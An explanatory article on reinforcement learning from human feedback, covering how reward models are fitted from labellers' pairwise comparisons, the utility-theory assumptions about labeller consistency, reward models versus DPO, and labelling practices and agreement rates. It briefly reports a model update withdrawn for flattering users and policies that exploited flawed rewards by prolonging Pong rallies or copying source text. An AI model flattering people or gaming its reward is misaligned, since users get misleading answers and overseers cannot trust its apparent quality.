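# Learning a reward from human comparisons to fine-tune chat models, and what it assumes about the labellers

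## Chat models, human comparisons and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to fit people's judgements of its answers. Developers show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a second model that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT with this method, and the makers of rival assistants such as Claude and Gemini have also used versions of it. Because developers infer the scores from people's choices, the scores' accuracy depends on whether the assumptions about those people are correct.

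### Predicting text and answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over web pages, books and code and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

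Pretraining produces a base model, which is very good at continuing documents, but answering a question is a different task. In *Post-training*, a chapter of their language-processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint an early failure of OpenAI's GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable way to continue a document, since such a line could easily appear in a list of similar ones. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, has a similar example, in which a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

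Ignorance isn't the trouble here. The introduction to the RLHF Book gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, which is correct, then wanders off to the governor of Florida and ends up among scraps of website text about plant breeding and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. The fact was in the base model all along. (The contrast is softer now than it was in 2022: Lambert notes that better mixtures of training data have made recent base models more flexible.)

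In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A bigger model is better at predicting web pages, but it does not necessarily follow instructions better, because predicting web pages accurately includes predicting their mistakes and insults.

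### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. The simplest kind uses demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. Developers hire writers to compose these, but they also convert old question-answering datasets with templates or have another language model write examples.

The training objective is still next-token prediction, and only the documents change. Once the model has trained on enough documents in which an answer follows a question, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. Jurafsky and Martin say this training costs a small fraction of what pretraining does.

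A demonstration, though, contains only one good answer. Training on it makes that wording more likely, token by token, but it contains no information about which of two other answers is better or what to avoid. There are probably thousands of decent ways to explain the moon landing to a child, and a person who couldn't write any of them well can still read two and pick the better one.

### The three steps of RLHF

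RLHF usually starts from the model trained on demonstrations and adds three steps. First, developers collect comparisons: the model writes several answers to a prompt (the text that a user types in), and a person called a labeller records which answer in a pair is better. Next, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, so that the answers labellers chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this last step.

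Ouyang and colleagues describe the same sequence but number the steps differently, counting the demonstrations as step one and the comparisons and reward model together as step two.

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* explains that developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, replacing the part that outputs next-token probabilities with a small part that outputs one score. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model learned about language in pretraining, and only the scoring part is new.

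Developers call the model they are training at this stage the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), where it means a rule for choosing actions. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy is to turn the heater on below a certain temperature. A chat model's policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Training moves probability from some answers to others. A game-playing program's reward depends on whether it won or lost, but a chat model's reward comes from an estimate of what labellers would have preferred, which can be wrong.

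RLHF is no longer the only training done after pretraining. The RLHF Book treats it as one of three parts, alongside training on demonstrations, which comes first, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. Lambert says that much of the feedback today comes from AI models rather than human labellers. Training still relies on human preferences, or an imitation of them, for tasks with no answer key.

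### One request, three answers

The moon landing is a request of that kind. Suppose a policy has produced three answers for the six-year-old:

- **A.** "In 1969 three astronauts flew to the Moon. Two of them walked on it and picked up some rocks. Then they all flew home."
- **B.** "Imagine a rocket as tall as a skyscraper! Brave astronauts rode it all the way to the Moon. They bounced around like kangaroos, because nothing weighs anything up there, and they left a flag behind."
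- **C.** "On 20 July 1969 the lunar module Eagle landed in the Sea of Tranquility with Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin aboard, while Michael Collins orbited above in the command module. They collected about 21 kilograms of rock and returned to Earth on 24 July."

A is correct, short and a bit dull. B would hold a child's attention, but it includes the false claim that objects on the Moon have no weight. They weigh about a sixth of what they do on Earth. C is accurate and contains the most information, but a six-year-old would not understand most of it.

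### Utility, with and without gaps

A utility assigns a number to each answer, with higher numbers for better answers. If a labeller prefers B to A and A to C, utilities of 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C fit her choices, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, in which case these two sets of numbers represent the same utility. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, calls ordinal utility the simplest model and devotes most of its space to it.

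In a cardinal utility, the gaps between the numbers have meaning, as well as their order. If B, A and C have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, B is as far above A as A is above C. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, B is 98 times as far above A as A is above C. Temperature works the same way. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but it makes sense to say that one afternoon warmed up twice as much as another.

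RLHF needs a cardinal reward, in which the sizes of the differences matter as well as the order, because a policy assigns probabilities to responses and is trained to raise the average reward. Suppose a labeller ranks response A above B and B above C. One policy always gives B, and another gives A half the time and C the other half. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the policies tie, since A and C average 2. With rewards of 100, 2 and 1, the mixture scores far higher, and with 3, 2.9 and 1, always giving B scores higher. All three sets of rewards fit the labeller's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which policy to train. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also requires a cardinal reward, since whether an improvement is worth some drift depends on how large the improvement is.

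In economic theory, the gap in utility between two options can be inferred from choices between lotteries, as the notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* explain. Suppose a labeller can have either A for certain or a gamble between B and C. The odds at which she has no preference determine where A lies between the other two. In practice, labellers just see two answers and pick one, and a single pick shows which answer a labeller prefers but not how strongly. Developers instead estimate the gap from how often each answer is picked, using an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, under which a 95-to-5 split implies a large difference in utility and a 55-to-45 split a small one. If every labeller picked B over A every time, the choices would show that B was better but not by how much, because the method relies on variation in people's choices to estimate the gap.

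Whether a person's preferences fit on a cardinal scale at all is a separate matter, and it has a classic answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, names a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as the result that RLHF leans on. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: faced with any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers B to A and A to C also prefers B to C.
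- Continuity: if A lies between B and C, then some lottery between B and C is exactly as good as A.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when the same third possibility, at the same odds, enters both.

A person who meets all four chooses as if maximising the average of a single utility function.

Lambert thinks essentially none of this holds in RLHF. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also challenges the assumption that utility or reward functions can represent human preferences, and criticizes AI researchers for often taking it for granted. These are sweeping claims, and people can fall short of the theorem's conditions by a little or a lot. RLHF also raises problems the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem concerns one person at one time and RLHF pools many people over weeks or months.

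### What "consistent labellers" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different things, and labellers can manage one of them while failing another.

One assumption is that a labeller judges the same pair of responses consistently over time. Developers could check this by showing her responses A and B on Monday and again on Thursday. She doesn't have to make the same choice every time, because the method expects some variation. She can pick B seven times in ten, as long as that rate stays about the same. Problems arise if her standards change as she works through the comparisons, or after she has finished, while developers are still training with her old choices.

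A labeller can make the same choices every time and still have no ranking. Suppose he prefers B to A because B is livelier, A to C because a child could follow A, and C to B because B has that false line about weight. No utilities fit these choices, because B's would have to be higher than A's, A's higher than C's, and C's higher than B's. He has a sensible reason for each choice, but he weighs a different quality each time. Fitting a single ranking is therefore a separate assumption about a person's choices, and the more qualities an answer has, the more chances there are to violate it.

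The usual reward model also assumes that people agree with one another. A parent might rank B first, a primary-school teacher A, and a space enthusiast C, even if each of them answers the same way every time and ranks the three without contradiction. The model gives each answer one score and has no input for who is asking, so it has to compromise among the three. Ouyang and colleagues said their training reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than "human values" in some broader sense. If one labeller picks A and another picks B, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from an explanation, and you can't tell which from that one comparison. Lambert lists it as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or signal.

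Last, labellers can err in the same direction. Suppose every labeller reads quickly, misses the false line about weight and picks B. They would all pick B again next week, their rankings contain no loops, and nobody dissents, so they look ideal by every other measure. The reward model will learn from them that B is the best answer. Random errors do much less harm because some favour A and others favour B, so they roughly cancel over enough comparisons. A shared mistake doesn't cancel, and hiring more labellers who read the same way only makes the wrong estimate more certain. To catch it, somebody has to check the answers against something other than the labellers' choices, in this case the fact that things have weight on the Moon.

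## Why a learned reward became the training signal

Nobody knows how to write a program that correctly scores answers to the moon-landing request. A program could check for the date and the astronauts' names, but answer C has all of those and a six-year-old still couldn't follow it. If a program could score answers correctly, there would be no need for labellers or for worrying about their consistency.

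Most of what people ask of chat models is work that a program can't easily mark. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort prompts from OpenAI's customers, and about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 18% were for classification or question answering, which a program can often mark.

Researchers had formulas for scoring some kinds of writing, but they worked badly. ROUGE, a common one for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a model trained only on demonstrations, labellers chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained with RLHF, which wrote better summaries, the figure fell to about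 50%, no better than chance.

### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Developers who have no formula for what they want can still demonstrate it to the model. But a demonstration contains only one good answer, and Stiennon and colleagues list other problems with this approach. Training on demonstrations treats inventing a fact the same as picking the wrong synonym, since both depart from the demonstrated text. It also teaches the model to imitate the bad demonstrations along with the good ones.

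Some behaviours are very hard to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips by making 900 such comparisons in less than an hour.

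People who can recognise a good answer could also mark it out of ten. A mark would contain more information than a comparison, but one person's seven may be another's five, and the same person may mark the same answer differently at different times. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report the same impression from early trials with text in a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

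To test how much training loses by using comparisons instead of scores, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller, a program that knew the true score of every clip. On the robot tasks, learning from its comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. This is decent evidence that comparisons are good enough for fitting a reward, but the test did not involve human labellers. The claim that people find comparisons easier depends on the researchers' experience of running these studies.

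### Making a few judgements go a long way

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and it makes too many attempts for people to score them all. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million samples, but collected 60,000 human judgements for summarisation and 5,000 for a simpler task, writing in a given style. That is about 33 samples per judgement for summarisation and 400 for the style task. A reward model trained on those judgements could score every sample.

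Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of their program's interactions with its environment, and estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. For an Atari game, they calculated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Once labour costs about as much as computing, reducing the number of labels further saves little.

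The drawback of this saving is that the reward model mostly scores attempts no labeller has seen. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made rallies very long. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current behaviour during training fixed this.

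Language models can have the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy while collecting new comparisons, and another using only comparisons of the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. On the style tasks, collecting comparisons during training made no real difference, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

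### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues mostly worked on tasks that already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the learning program. These were eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair, usually in three to five seconds.

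On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Human comparisons were usually slightly less useful than the simulated labeller's. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The program did better than standard reinforcement learning on Enduro, a racing game, because labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game's own score gave too little guidance. On Q*bert it never got past the first level. Each result with human labellers comes from a single training run, so small differences don't mean much. Still, the hidden scoring rule let the researchers check the policy against a standard independent of the labellers, which work on chat models usually lacks.

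Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. Other groups had already used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems, but this work combined human feedback with a large pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning used 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

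Summarisation went less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues tried again with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then had labellers compare each model's summaries with those the posters had written. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times that size, trained only on demonstrations, 43% of the time.

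The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and demonstration training for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. The remaining advantage is still large, but the demonstrations were only the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. The labelling took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from also collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF beat training on the Reddit summaries, but not that labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

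Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to a wide range of requests, with about 40 contractors as labellers. In their best-known result, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned reward, because InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations and GPT-3 wasn't.

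A better test compares InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained on demonstrations alone. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time, which is the best estimate in the paper of the combined effect of the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. But InstructGPT had the comparison data as well as the demonstrations, and at the largest size its training used about 12 times as much compute. That was still under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

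ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, OpenAI collected new dialogue data by having people write whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It still used the method of learning a reward that had started with robots and Atari games.

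### What the win rates leave open

Apart from the robot and Atari scores, nearly all of these results are win rates judged by the same kind of labellers who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". A high win rate shows that training fitted the model to the labellers' choices, but not that those choices reflect what anybody cares about.

Ouyang and colleagues partly checked this by hiring a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model hadn't simply picked up the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group came from the same vendors and did the same paid task. If the first group tended to read too quickly and miss the false line about weight in answer B, the second group probably would too.

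Some of their other tests asked narrower questions than which answer is better, and the results were uneven:

- When an answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.
- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, most InstructGPT models were somewhat more truthful than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. This is the model whose answers labellers had preferred to those of the full GPT-3.
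- With a prompt asking for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and there was no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

So the models that labellers preferred were better in some ways that matter and no better in others, and you can't tell which from the win rate alone. People can also prefer an answer because it flatters them, which is why OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

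### Why not train on the comparisons directly?

Even if RLHF beats training on demonstrations, it isn't obvious why it needs a reward model. Everything the reward model learns about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and passing data through an extra model can't add information but can lose some. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

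Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and the other is that training finds the best fit at every stage.

Then they ran the comparison, again on summaries of Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same model, used the same human comparisons and updated the policy with DPO. On the direct route, they trained the policy on the human comparisons. On the other, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring summary from each set. The reward-model route did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied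 the amount of data. A reward model could even improve a policy already trained on the same comparisons, with no new human judgements.

This contradicts the theory, so one of its conditions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that the reward-model route just benefits from extra samples. Its advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a single model, which is evidence against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data. They don't claim to have ruled these explanations out completely.

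One explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model has to learn what a good summary looks like, while a policy has to learn what to write next at every point in every summary. The reward model is therefore easier to learn accurately from a limited number of comparisons. Training the policy on that reward then narrows the search to policies that do well by a fairly simple standard.

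If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so there was hardly any writing to do, and the reward model added about one percentage point at most. The second replaced preferences with a version of ROUGE. A reward model could judge summaries by that standard only if it had learned the reference summary for each post, and then it could generate that summary itself. Here the reward model added nothing. I'd put more weight on these two tests than on the rest of the argument, because their results could have contradicted the explanation. However, they cover only summarisation, and in the two-word test GPT-4o supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts.

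A policy can serve as a reward model if you score each answer by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. Policies used this way usually rank answers less accurately than ordinary reward models. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be careful about one explanation suggested by some researchers, that a policy has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

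Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. They also trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. Used as an implicit reward model, it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it couldn't produce a single valid route. They think the real problem is that a policy's score depends heavily on the exact tokens in an answer, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase.

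They are challenging other researchers' version of the idea, and their results don't undo the advantage that Swamy and colleagues measured. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* relies partly on the finding that ordinary reward models fit the same comparisons better than policies do, and sensitivity to wording, rather than the difficulty of writing, could explain that. The advantage of a separate reward model looks fairly solid to me, at least for summaries, but the reason for it is still open.

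The advantage also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens with unlimited data when either the policy or the reward model is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, the order reverses. The second case is plausible, since InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion.

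They also find that a reward model can be more accurate than DPO when data is limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of an answer's d features, and developers have n comparisons. In the constructed example, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that looks for a small set of relevant features can reduce the error to about k log(d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, that is about 92/n instead of 10,000/n, ignoring constants. Whether real preferences are this sparse has to be tested, and the proof assumes a much simpler reward model than a neural network.

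More recent work fits the idea that a reward model helps only to the extent that it judges better than the policy writes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language models to act as reward models. The training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10% but hardly improved a 1.7-billion-parameter one. When the small model judged its own answers, the resulting reward didn't improve the policy.

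Unlike plain DPO, the reward-model route also uses fresh answers from the policy, which may account for some of its benefit. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO gives much stronger results if developers keep collecting comparisons of the updated model's answers. *Aletheia* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that learn to judge computer code. DPO on a fixed dataset trailed a method that used fresh samples by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points at 14 billion, the largest size, so stale data does less harm to larger models.

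### Preference rewards beside checkable ones

In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable models still almost always fitted a reward model to preferences and then used reinforcement learning, citing the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3 among others. They noted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also used reinforcement learning. But when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, no labeller has to compare responses, so it doesn't matter whether people's preferences are consistent.

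The two kinds of reward overlap. *Aletheia* concerns models that learn from checkable outcomes and then judge code, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses a language model to judge mathematical answers. If an AI model that gives preference feedback learned its standards from people's choices, replacing the labellers with it doesn't remove their influence, and it adds the model's own mistakes.

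These papers compare methods but don't report what proportions of a current commercial assistant's training come from human preferences, AI feedback and checkable answers, so those proportions are much harder to establish.

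## How comparisons are collected and how often labellers agree

Most comparisons come from contractors whom developers find through freelancing sites or data-labelling companies. Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering the data in several batches. He says developers throw out much of the early batches while they work out what they want. He calls this process the most opaque part of the training that follows pretraining. The fullest accounts of it are still a few papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022.

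### Hiring and screening

Ouyang and colleagues found contract labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text likely to upset people, ranked answers by quality, wrote answers to sensitive requests, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. On the flagging and ranking tasks, the researchers looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time. Any later agreement among the labellers was therefore partly a result of choosing people who already judged as the researchers did. Of the nineteen labellers who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

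*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not select for agreement. Writing is much quicker to check than labels, and the researchers guessed that people who write well also judge well.

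### What developers ask labellers to judge

Ouyang and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Even in the evaluations, labellers were to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

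Under the training rules, a labeller could pick answer B about the moon landing because it would hold a child's attention, even though it says something false about weight. Under the evaluation rules, she should pick A unless she thinks B is much more helpful and the mistake is slight. Two careful labellers could apply that exception differently, so clear instructions don't remove all disagreement.

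Bai and colleagues mostly let workers use their own idea of what was helpful. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking from them. Workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

Outsiders can rarely check this for newer models because labs normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

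### Ties and "slightly better"

In Anthropic's interface, workers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply and produced about four comparisons. Lambert says workers marked their choices on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one reply. Other interfaces use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

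Developers usually discard most of this detail before training by reducing each judgement to a chosen answer and a rejected one. Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to mark ties, then dropped the ties from the training data. Dropping them discards good evidence that the gap in utility between two answers is small.

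People vary widely in how often they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, so some pairs marked as ties probably did differ in quality.

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers record their confidence on a nine-point scale. They found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including in training, though they used only confident labels to choose between reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise tests models only on "much better" judgements, because people who had said "slightly better" chose the same side three days later in just 17 of 29 cases. A noisy label still adds a little information to a large training set, but including it in a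 test penalises models for failing to predict a nearly random choice.

### Ranking four to nine answers at once

InstructGPT's labellers read each answer to a prompt separately, rated it from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to that prompt from best to worst, rather than judging them in pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank several answers at once so that they could collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The labeller reads the prompt and each answer once, however many pairs the ranking contains. Ziegler and colleagues had shown labellers four options for the same reason, but asked only for the best, which gives three comparisons.

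The 36 comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, because each of the nine answers appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the particular answers it had seen and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in one training step, which also let the reward model score each answer only once.

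A ranking also can't contain a loop, where a labeller comparing answers in pairs prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When she ranks all three together, she has to put one first. InstructGPT's rankings therefore couldn't show how often labellers' preferences among answers to the same prompt formed loops.

### When labellers judge the wrong thing

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers favoured summaries copied from the source text, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying.

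The quality checks didn't catch this. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. These questions mostly test whether a labeller agrees with other labellers, so they can miss a habit that labellers share. The reward model also learned from new labels throughout training, so it might have used some of a poor worker's labels before Scale AI identified that worker.

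Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before writing the instructions. New labellers practised on a shared set of summaries, and were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. They stayed only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They were paid by the hour, so they did not earn more by rushing.

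Labellers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches, which left time for checking, and kept measuring agreement. They answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the lowest performers.

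Agreement between labellers and researchers reached 77%. Because so many measures were introduced at once, it's impossible to tell which of them mattered. All of them also push labellers towards the researchers' idea of a good summary, which helps only if that idea is right.

### Collecting comparisons from users

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to a question and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted from the prompt, which a contractor would have to guess, and often knows more about the subject too. However, *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and that the usual checks don't work. The company can't slip in test questions because it doesn't control what people ask, and it can't require anyone to judge the same pair twice.

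Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model more often than one who clicks at random. They give each user an attentiveness score η between 0 and 1. If a fully attentive person would choose the stronger model's answer with probability p, this user chooses it with probability

½ + η(p − ½).

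The parameter η measures how attentive a user is, from 0, where the user is equally likely to choose either response, to 1, where the choice is as informative as a careful labeller's. Developers estimate η from each user's past choices and train only on labels from attentive users.

A user's choices alone can't determine her attentiveness, η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive, with the stronger model better in 60% of cases, or she may have an attentiveness of 0.2, with the stronger model always better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to find out how often the stronger model is better. Estimating η for an individual user also requires many choices. After 100 choices, the standard error on a user's rate is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from random clicking.

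More seriously, the main version of the method assumes the stronger model's true win rate is the same for every user. It therefore can't distinguish a careless user from one who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style, and the filter would remove the careful user's labels too. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if differences in taste follow those groups.

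### How often labellers agree

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four. The last column of this table therefore rescales each rate so that random guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%.

| Source | Who is compared | Options | Agreement | Rescaled |
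|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 45% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labellers with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 55% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 2 | about 63% | 26% |
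| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Labellers with each other | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Labellers with researchers | 4 | 38% | 17% |

The 61% among Ziegler and colleagues themselves looks low, but with four options it is about as good as 73% with two. Their labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which is what you'd expect if they had settled on a standard of their own, such as copying. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, and on the sentiment task the order was reversed, at 38% and 44%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries as the rates between labellers and researchers.)

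InstructGPT's held-out labellers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened labellers did. This gap may not be due to screening, because the held-out group produced none of the training data and probably judged different pairs under different instructions. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another, but the difference is within the margin of error.

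Agreement also depends heavily on which answers people compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some disagreement comes from things people overlook or read differently, although discussion can also make people go along with a colleague.

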